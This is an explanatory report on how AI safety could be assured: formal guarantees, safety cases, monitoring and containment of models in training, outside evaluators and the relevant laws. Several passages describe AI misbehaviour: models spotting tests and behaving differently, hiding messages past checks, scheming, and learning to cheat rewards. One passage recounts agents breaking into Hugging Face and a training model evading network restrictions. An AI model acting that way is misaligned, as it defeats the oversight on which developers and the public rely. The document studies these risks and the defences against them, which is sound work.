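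## Could a proof show that an advanced AI system is safe?

An advanced AI system may write software, advise patients and run machinery, so nobody can list everything it must never do the way a clinician can for an infusion pump. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that once an AI system is dangerous enough, its developer should have to provide a safety guarantee that puts a number on the risk. The paper's seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

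They do not think tests alone can support such a guarantee. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification in that model and issues a certificate that other people can check.

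Suppose the hospital gives its pump an AI controller, a neural network that chooses a new dose every hour from readings of the patient's condition. The engineers write `b` for the millilitres of drug in the patient's body just after a dose, and `u` for the next dose. Doctors tell them that every patient clears at least 20% of the drug in an hour, so at most `0.8b` is left when the next dose arrives. The world model is that the body holds at most `0.8b + u` after that dose. The safety specification is `b ≤ 50`, because a larger amount would be dangerous.

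Suppose the verifier can show that the controller never chooses a dose above 10 ml. If the body holds at most 50 ml now, it will hold at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 ml after the next dose. A patient who starts with none of the drug therefore stays within the limit throughout the treatment.

Few systems will allow a proof this simple. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computing. Any such figure has to allow for errors in the model. In their example, the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most `ε`. If a system is provably safe in the model for `n` steps, it is safe in the real world with probability at least `(1 − ε)^n`. For a pump whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the guaranteed probability of safety would be about 98% over a day and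 49% over a month.

The proposal grades each part by how much safety it would provide. For world models, level 0 means having no model at all. Higher levels include a simulator that nobody can see inside, then models that human experts have fully audited, then models that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8. At level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not think formal proofs need to go that far, since a proof checker can check them.

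A regulator assessing the pump would receive something like this:

| Item | For the pump | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The body clears at least 20% of the drug in an hour | Whether this is true of every patient |
| Safety specification | `b ≤ 50` | Whether 50 ml is harmless, and who chose the limit |
| Certificate | A proof that the controller keeps to the limit in the model | Which checker accepted it, and on which axioms |
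| Controller | The network on the ward | Whether it is the network in the proof |

Dalrymple and colleagues see this as an advantage for democratic oversight. Outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, and a regulator can reject an assumption that society does not accept. Ideally, they say, the public would deliberate about how much risk is acceptable. But the audits they describe would be done by "human domain experts", who for the pump would be doctors who know how the body clears the drug, so the regulator would mostly be judging whether the right experts had done the audit.

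Auditing becomes harder when the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest leaving the behaviour open, so that the model lists what a person might do and the verifier checks every possibility. For example, a model of the pump could allow a nurse to change the settings at any moment. Fewer systems will pass as the list gets longer.

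### A dose limit and a chatbot

The pump has one output, a dose, and doctors can agree on how much is dangerous. Suppose the hospital also offers a general AI assistant, and a patient asks it whether she can take a second painkiller. The answer "yes" may be harmless or fatal, depending on her kidneys, what she has already taken, and whether she has told the truth about either.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how engineers might specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. The specification would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to determine what such a system believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

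Engineers could choose something easier to measure, such as whether an answer contains phrases from a forbidden list. A system strongly optimized to satisfy that rule may produce dangerous advice that uses none of the phrases. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Some of the proposal's own examples have the same difficulty. One is an AI system for medical diagnosis, whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. That specification is in English, and somebody would still have to define "effective" mathematically. Another example, translating a program from one programming language to another, is much closer to something engineers could prove correct, because the old program already defines what the new one should do.

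*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by one of the people behind it, accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Its author thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Most ministers would ask whether a developer can prove that a general assistant is safe, and the proposal's supporters and critics largely agree that the answer is no.

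### Does the model have to match the world?

The two sides still disagree about narrower systems. Like Fetzer, critics object that a proof does not cover the physical world. One critic, quoted in the defence, cites the spacecraft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make its software fail, but nobody had proved anything about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have ruined it.

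Proponents reply that the model in a safety proof can be imprecise as long as it is not wrong. The pump's engineers need a minimum clearance rate that holds for every patient, not the exact rate for each one. "At least 20%" covers both a patient who clears 20% of the drug and one who clears 60%. Similarly, the engineers only need to know that the body contains no more than 50 ml of the drug at the start, not the exact amount. This answers the critics' complaint that a proof would require complete data about the starting conditions.

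Somebody must still know that the limit used in the proof is true. If a patient with failing kidneys clears only 10% in an hour, hourly doses of 10 ml will raise the amount in the body towards 100 ml, twice the safe level. The defence also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot learned to beat most people, and a bad approximation would only lose it a point, but as the author acknowledges, the simulation had no certified limit on its error.

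Supporters would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If a blood test shows 45 ml an hour after the patient had 50 ml, the monitor detects that the model is wrong, because the model predicted at most 40 ml. It can then switch control to a simpler backup that stops the drug. These safeguards make the objection much weaker for the pump, if the hospital can measure the drug in time.

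The backup also helps answer the objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. At each step, the verifier has to show only that the backup could still rescue the patient a step or two later, not that the AI controller will be safe for a month. This requires a backup that works. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, and an assistant cannot take back advice that a patient has already followed.

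### Can anyone specify the dangers that matter most?

Critics especially doubt that a proof could show the safety of machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. They argue that predicting whether a new sequence is harmful would mean simulating an entire human body. A defender of the approach proposes a narrower check, based on the fact that a virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anybody. A verifier could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and pass the sequence if no pair would let the virus in. The check would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, which the defender accepts for the sake of caution.

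This answers the claim about simulating whole bodies well, but it covers less than the original proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted the machine to refuse sequences that could help someone make toxic chemicals as well as viruses, and a toxin does not need to enter cells the way a virus does. The author also admits that parts of the plan are too hard for current technology. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because engineers may be able to specify one route to harm but cannot show that they have listed them all.

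There is a similar gap between what people want and what is written in a specification. According to the defence, engineers can mark out dangerous states, as they do with `b ≤ 50`, instead of defining safety in general. On this view, people can also at least inspect a written specification, though this alone does not close the gap.

Another worry is that a very capable AI system could hide a message or a dangerous side effect in an answer that passes every check. If the pump's controller could choose among 1,024 acceptable dose schedules, its choice could carry ten bits of information. The proposed remedy is to prove that only one answer is correct, so that the system can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. That would work for a sum, but most practical tasks have many good answers. For those, a suggested fallback is to limit how much information the choice can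 carry.

Critics also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and so far they look right. AI systems already write difficult proofs, but those in Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment still made mistakes when writing specifications. According to the defence, AI will also help human experts with the models, for instance by showing them surprising consequences of what they have written, but it should not do the whole job, because a mistaken or deceptive AI system could build its own errors into the model.

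The last objection is that a buyer may have a flawless proof about a DNA machine but no way of knowing that the machine in the room matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring. With a chatbot on the internet, the buyer cannot even see the machine. The defence suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. The problem was still open in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme that grew out of these ideas, lists it among the challenges the programme has yet to solve. She writes that a regulator who accepts a developer's safety case needs good reason to trust that the proof is about the system in question.

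### What happened to the British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British body, committed £59 million to the programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified the AI's actions. In April 2025 the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on methods for providing such guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

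AI then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In November 2025 he cancelled a strand of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools, which people and AI systems would use to write models and check proofs.

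Dalrymple had also become less hopeful about guarantees for AI systems themselves. In January 2026 he told the Guardian that governments could not assume advanced AI was reliable, because the science needed for that was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", as Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports. He thought the next best option was to control AI systems and limit the damage they could do.

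The programme has since moved in that direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for AI in physical systems, although existing projects would be completed. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service, but companies were already making high-risk models openly available. Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on protecting society from attacks, beginning with computer security.

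ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their subjects range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, used verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, the verified parts held up when expert attackers tried to break in. The obstacle was the effort required, which rose steeply with the size of the system. ARIA hopes AI can now do most of that work.

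These projects could make society safer, and they are much more likely to succeed than an attempt to prove that a general assistant is harmless. But a minister who hears that the government is funding "mathematical guarantees for AI" should know that most of the new money is for proofs about software that AI writes or software that protects people from AI, not about the AI system itself. For example, a proof that a container stops an AI agent from reaching the internet does not show whether the agent gives good medical advice.

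### Proving something about a neural network

Part of the difficulty comes from the networks themselves. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many small units. A common kind of unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

A toy controller for the pump might have two units and one input, `x`, a pain score from 0 to 10. The first unit outputs `x`. The second outputs `x − 1`, or zero if that is negative. The dose in millilitres is the first output minus the second. The hospital wants a proof that the dose never exceeds 5 ml.

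A quick way to try to verify this is to track only the range of each unit's output. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 10 and the second's between 0 and 9, so the dose is at most 10 − 0 = 10 ml. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out a dose of 8 ml, because the method ignores that both outputs depend on the same pain score.

A slower way is to split the problem into cases:

- If `x` is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero. The dose is `x`, which is at most 1 ml.
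- If `x` is more than 1, the dose is `x − (x − 1)`, which is exactly 1 ml.

So the dose never exceeds 1 ml, and the rule holds. But each unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units can produce more than a million, and 300 can produce about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools avoid examining most of these cases by using rough ranges and splitting only some units into cases, but faster checks are still less precise.

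Dalrymple and colleagues describe a large body of research on verifying neural networks. The methods may apply only to certain classes of network, and the specification usually concerns the network's inputs and outputs. "The dose is at most 5 ml for every pain score" is a specification of this type, but "the advice is harmless" is not, even for a small network.

When a neural network controls physical equipment, a proof must also account for how the equipment behaves. Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". ARIA is looking instead at neural certificates. Engineers train AI to find a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe, and a small, trusted program checks that the function has the right properties. Finding the function may be very hard, but checking it is much easier. Nobody could hope to write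 such a function by hand for a power grid, but a person can do so for the pump. The function is the safety margin `50 − b`, which starts above zero and which no permitted dose can push below zero.

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and put a gatekeeper after it. For the pump, this could be a short program that passes on a dose only if `0.8b + u` is at most 50, and otherwise gives nothing. The proof then covers the short program, so the network can be any size. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that their guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the AI system works. This is the best reason to think that proofs could apply to very advanced AI, but the gatekeeper still needs a rule it can calculate, and nobody has such a rule for medical advice.

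### A guarantee or a list of tests?

Suppose a developer tells a minister it has proved that the chance of its AI system causing a serious accident is below one in a million a year, provided a certified world model is right. Only a few specialists can read the model, and they are 95% confident that it is right. If it is wrong, the proof sets no limit on that chance. The minister can therefore safely conclude only that the chance of an accident is at most about 5%. Almost all of that 5% comes from doubt about the model, which a better proof would not reduce.

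Another developer offers a single page in plain language. It asked its medical assistant 3,000 questions, chosen at random from those patients ask, and found no harmful answers. It tested only in English and did not include patients who lie about their age. If the tests resemble real use, the minister can be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is harmful. That is a much weaker claim than one in a million, but she can see what the tests left out, and she could approve the assistant for use in English only.

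The page of tests can also miss problems. The developer can list only the gaps it has thought of, and an AI system that recognises a test could pass all 3,000 questions and then behave differently on the ward. A sound guarantee would cover that behaviour too, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want one.

The pump's guarantee is more informative than its tests, because a kidney specialist can tell the regulator whether every patient clears 20% of the drug in an hour. Nobody can yet write the specification for a general assistant, so a minister has to rely on tests and other evidence. The difficult decisions concern systems in between, such as a power grid controller, where a certificate may be possible but very few people can assess the model behind it. Before giving the certificate more weight than the tests, the decision-maker needs to know whether anyone independent of the developer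 has searched for situations the model leaves out, and what they found. If nobody has, she will learn more from the tests and what they leave untested.

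## What do AI developers and governments rely on today?

No AI company can give a minister a proof that its general assistant is safe, so companies offer written arguments backed by tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Frontier" AI means general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to such models, since people have long doubted that the methods are practical even for more modest software.

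### A cyber safety case, claim by claim

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have published templates, including one for a "cyber inability argument" written in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case for a dangerous capability. The developer argues that the model cannot do the harmful thing, so it does not matter who tries to misuse it.

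Suppose a developer follows the template for the hospital's AI assistant. The details here are invented, but the levels are those of the template:

| Level | What the developer claims | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack when staff and patients use it | A claim about each way it could help an attacker |
| Risk model | It cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's network | A test that stands in for the real attack |
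| Proxy task | A model that could give such help could also break into a practice network | The judgement of security experts |
| Test conditions | The testers gave the model the tools, time and instructions a real attacker would have | Records of how the testers set it up |
| Result | The model failed in all 50 attempts | Logs of the attempts |

A board member can follow this from top to bottom, and an engineer can check the last row by opening the logs. The weakest step is from "it failed our test" to "it cannot help an attacker". That step depends on the practice network being no harder than a real one and the testers being as inventive as the attackers.

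It also relies on the number of attempts. If the model had a 1% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt, it would still fail all 50 about 60% of the time. An attacker who made 500 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once.

Feakins and colleagues found that the template itself omits an argument that CAE requires. It places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. The claim is also too strong, because no number of failed attacks could establish that there is "no risk".

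An inability argument stops working once the model passes the test. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument of this kind in GSN, with the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". They address two dangers under that goal. The model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it hides aims its developers would not accept. For each danger, they set out goals about the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence under each goal.

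Their reasoning about the weapons goes roughly like this:

- The model learnt about these weapons from its training data, and there is too much data to remove every mention.
- Training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some still get through.
- A further method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, which reduces the remaining risk.
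- A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left or pay for more protection.

In the last step, somebody decides how much danger the public will live with. A non-technical reader can easily overlook this step because it looks like administration. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research which suggests that deliberative alignment can cut the risk of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a model with millions of users could still scheme many times a day at a rate well below 1%, and the risk owner cannot tell from the argument whether that is acceptable.

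The sketch has the same weakness as the pump's list of causes. A model that shut down a power grid could make the top goal false without affecting either branch. Feakins and colleagues offer the sketch as a basic illustration, so the gap is a minor fault, but a real developer would have to justify its list of dangers.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York mainly object that AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" without enough of the method. The usual reason for using safety cases in AI is their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, and that reason no longer applies if AI developers leave out what those industries do.

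According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety cases mostly leave out what happens before the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds at it is only one step among many. In many AI safety cases, developers instead argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems at the end and did not find any. Feakins and colleagues would want the case to cover earlier choices too, such as what went into the training data, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

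They also ask who decides what counts as a danger. One influential framework, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. AI researchers recognise a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal as a hazard, but it is unclear whether the safety case would count it as one only when somebody can foresee harm on that scale. A health minister concerned about an assistant that harms patients one at a time could read a flawless case of this kind and learn nothing about that risk.

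Catastrophes also make risk hard to calculate. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If human extinction is treated as infinitely severe, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so the result is the same for a careful developer as for a reckless one. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer may stop when further protection would cost grossly more than it is worth. A board can at least discuss this rule in plain words, though people will disagree about how much avoiding a catastrophe is worth.

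Some of the criticism is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase is very similar to a risk case. An idea's history in one ministry is a poor reason to reject it for AI, where the developer usually knows far more than anyone who might object.

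Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They also think building the argument helps developers find its gaps.

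Their own paper illustrates this last point. They could object to the missing argument under "no risk of novel Cyberattack" because AISI's researchers had drawn a box for the claim and a line to the evidence. If the researchers had instead published fifty pages of test results and a paragraph saying they were satisfied, the same gap would have existed, but critics could not have pointed to a specific place where the argument was missing. Structured arguments have this advantage over unstructured evidence only if critics can see them. AISI published its template, but companies do not usually publish the cases for their own models.

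### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model that did the damage was not on sale, so a safety case written for its release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that score well, which can also teach the model to cheat.

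OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The documents would cover three kinds of protection. The fullest account of them is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- For alignment, people and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and the developer tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
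- For containment, teams attack the closed environment in which the model runs, to find ways out before the model does. The developer keeps records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, software watches for misbehaviour and raises alerts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

On monitoring, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the software that scores the model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because a model that loses points for stating a bad plan may learn to stop stating it.

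The rules for people are easier for a non-specialist to judge. After the training team writes its safety case, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin pausing every affected run.

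The dissent report directly counters confirmation bias, and resembles what BlackBerry QNX did when it asked its engineers for their doubts. It could still fail if the dissenter hopes for promotion from the people who want the run to go ahead. The veto has a similar limit because only senior employees hold one. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have one too. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts they would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they rely on a list of risks, which could be incomplete.

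The guidelines are written in ordinary prose, and their published headings include no mathematical proof or notation such as GSN or CAE. The automatic pause is the closest thing to a formal rule. A computer can enforce it without anyone's judgement, though a person still has to decide which alerts count as priorities.

The September guidelines partly answer the complaint from York, since they deal with a model while it is still in training, but they don't cover what happens when staff or customers use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers all three stages and reports that the company has introduced safety cases as a process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before it is released to the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees some of these decisions.

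Outsiders could run simple tests of two claims in the November document. The first is that OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live connection to the internet. The second, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), is that its "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. A board member could ask for a timed demonstration of this without understanding neural networks. The internet claim needs more careful checking, because on 20 September a model in training got around the company's network restrictions through a badly configured service, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

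### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for handling dangerous models. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of company plans, quotes an earlier Anthropic commitment to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue the wrong goals. This would effectively be a safety case for one kind of risk, identifying the most pressing risks and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

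The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 centres on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they could cause serious harm and which safeguards it has, and then judges how much risk remains. The reports are written in prose and rest on tests, monitoring and expert judgement, not on proof. Anthropic publishes them with some redactions. In some circumstances, the policy also provides for outside reviewers, who see a version with few or no redactions.

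Anyone can read a safety conclusion written in prose, but the wording can be imprecise. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Readers cannot tell from this whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Officials also have no common scale for comparing Anthropic's "very low" with another company's "low", and would do better to ask each company what would have made it choose a different word.

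### Who sees the full case

Even a clear safety case can't inform the public if they never see it. This is a particular problem for AI because much of the evidence is a trade secret, and some of it, such as a full account of how a model's safeguards work, could help an attacker get past those safeguards.

OpenAI's solution is to let chosen outsiders look on everybody else's behalf. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of "embedded" assessments, partly to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the company's terms at length, access differs a good deal between them:

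| Who | What they see | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material |
| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not settled in the terms that thezvi quotes |
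| Transluce | Selected models, tests of alignment and the documents of the safety case | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's part shows what an assessor can do that a reader cannot. It will examine four claims, which together make a small safety case about whether a model could secretly work against its developer:

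1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its safeguards.
2. Determined testing does not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model has not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using it.
4. If it did try, its reasoning would give it away.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because an absence of recorded attempts would prove little if the model's reasoning could hide a plan. The second claim is similarly weakened if the model notices it is being tested. A reader without training in AI can see how the claims depend on one another, and could reasonably ask Apollo to report on the fourth claim first. But only someone with access to the training records and the unreleased models can find out whether any of the four is true.

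Redaction can then remove information the reader needs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

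A public report on the infusion pump might read, "The flow sensor never reads more than 5% low. [Evidence removed.]" A doctor could not tell from this that the technician tested only new sensors. If the assessor added "we could not judge old sensors from the evidence we saw", the doctor would have most of what she needs without seeing any secret. A public summary can safely omit much of the detail as long as it keeps the limits of the evidence, which are the first thing to look for.

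How much an assessor can find also depends on the terms of access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Thezvi points out that the November agreements fall well short of this. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and are limited in which staff they can speak to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although a financial auditor would begin with the equivalent check on a company's accounts.

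Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired are more critical of the terms and think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, and they dispute this. They have reason to be hostile, but they also know what the company's records contain. Whoever is right, an employee who reads about their case may hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

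Anthropic has offered METR "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, and has told staff to share information with METR apart from a few categories, such as the designs of its models. This is broader than OpenAI's agreements. Withholding designs is understandable for a company with rivals, but a model's design could also make its reasoning harder to monitor, so the exception matters for safety. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from an earlier pilot. A reader who has only the published findings cannot tell how many are missing.

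### What the law requires, and in what form

Lawmakers have mostly asked for documents. In the European Union, the AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, which must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report is very close to a safety case, and a board member should want to know those conditions. The code lets the developer choose the notation and does not require a proof. The public may get only a summary, without material that is commercially sensitive or would weaken the safeguards.

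California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a court or an investigator may be able to read the redacted parts later.

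OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both the California act and the European code. The framework mainly covers released models. In some cases it also covers internal use, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight, though this addition may have looked minor before July 2026.

Neither set of rules sets the level of risk that counts as safe enough. The developer proposes a level and then argues that it has met that level. The same is true of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the United States Congress that would turn state requirements like California's into federal law. Thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill includes public frameworks, model reports and redactions but no duty to bring catastrophic risk below a set level. A minister told that a company "complies with the law" should not assume that any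 official has judged the model safe.

Audits could help with this, depending on what the auditor has to check. Under Illinois's SB 315, independent audits begin in 2028, and California adopted a law on AI auditors in 2026. Many auditors could check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, since this mostly means comparing records with rules. Checking whether the framework would keep people safe if followed perfectly is much harder, and takes someone who could have written a better one. QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod would have failed at even the easier task.

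The White House Accord, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for internal controls, a committee of each company's board and an external auditor. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as a way of keeping to the accord. They may well be, but the company chose the assessors, had to agree to the scope of their work and could end the programme without breaking any law.

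The United States government has controlled some releases directly, with no published argument on either side. In June 2026 it withdrew public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, over security fears. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT 5.6 to only a small group of American companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser who now has ties to OpenAI, complains that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company would have to show to get approval. Part of the testing programme was classified. He predicted that the government would refuse every request until it had a standard. That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but he was right that a developer cannot write a good safety case for officials who have not said what they mean by "safe".

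Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI also proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building a model above each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

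OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, together with other tests, for deciding when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. A single number with an exact definition would appeal to an official who has to set a threshold.

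OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time to help develop a shared measure. But the scores come from the company's internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that nobody outside OpenAI can verify them.
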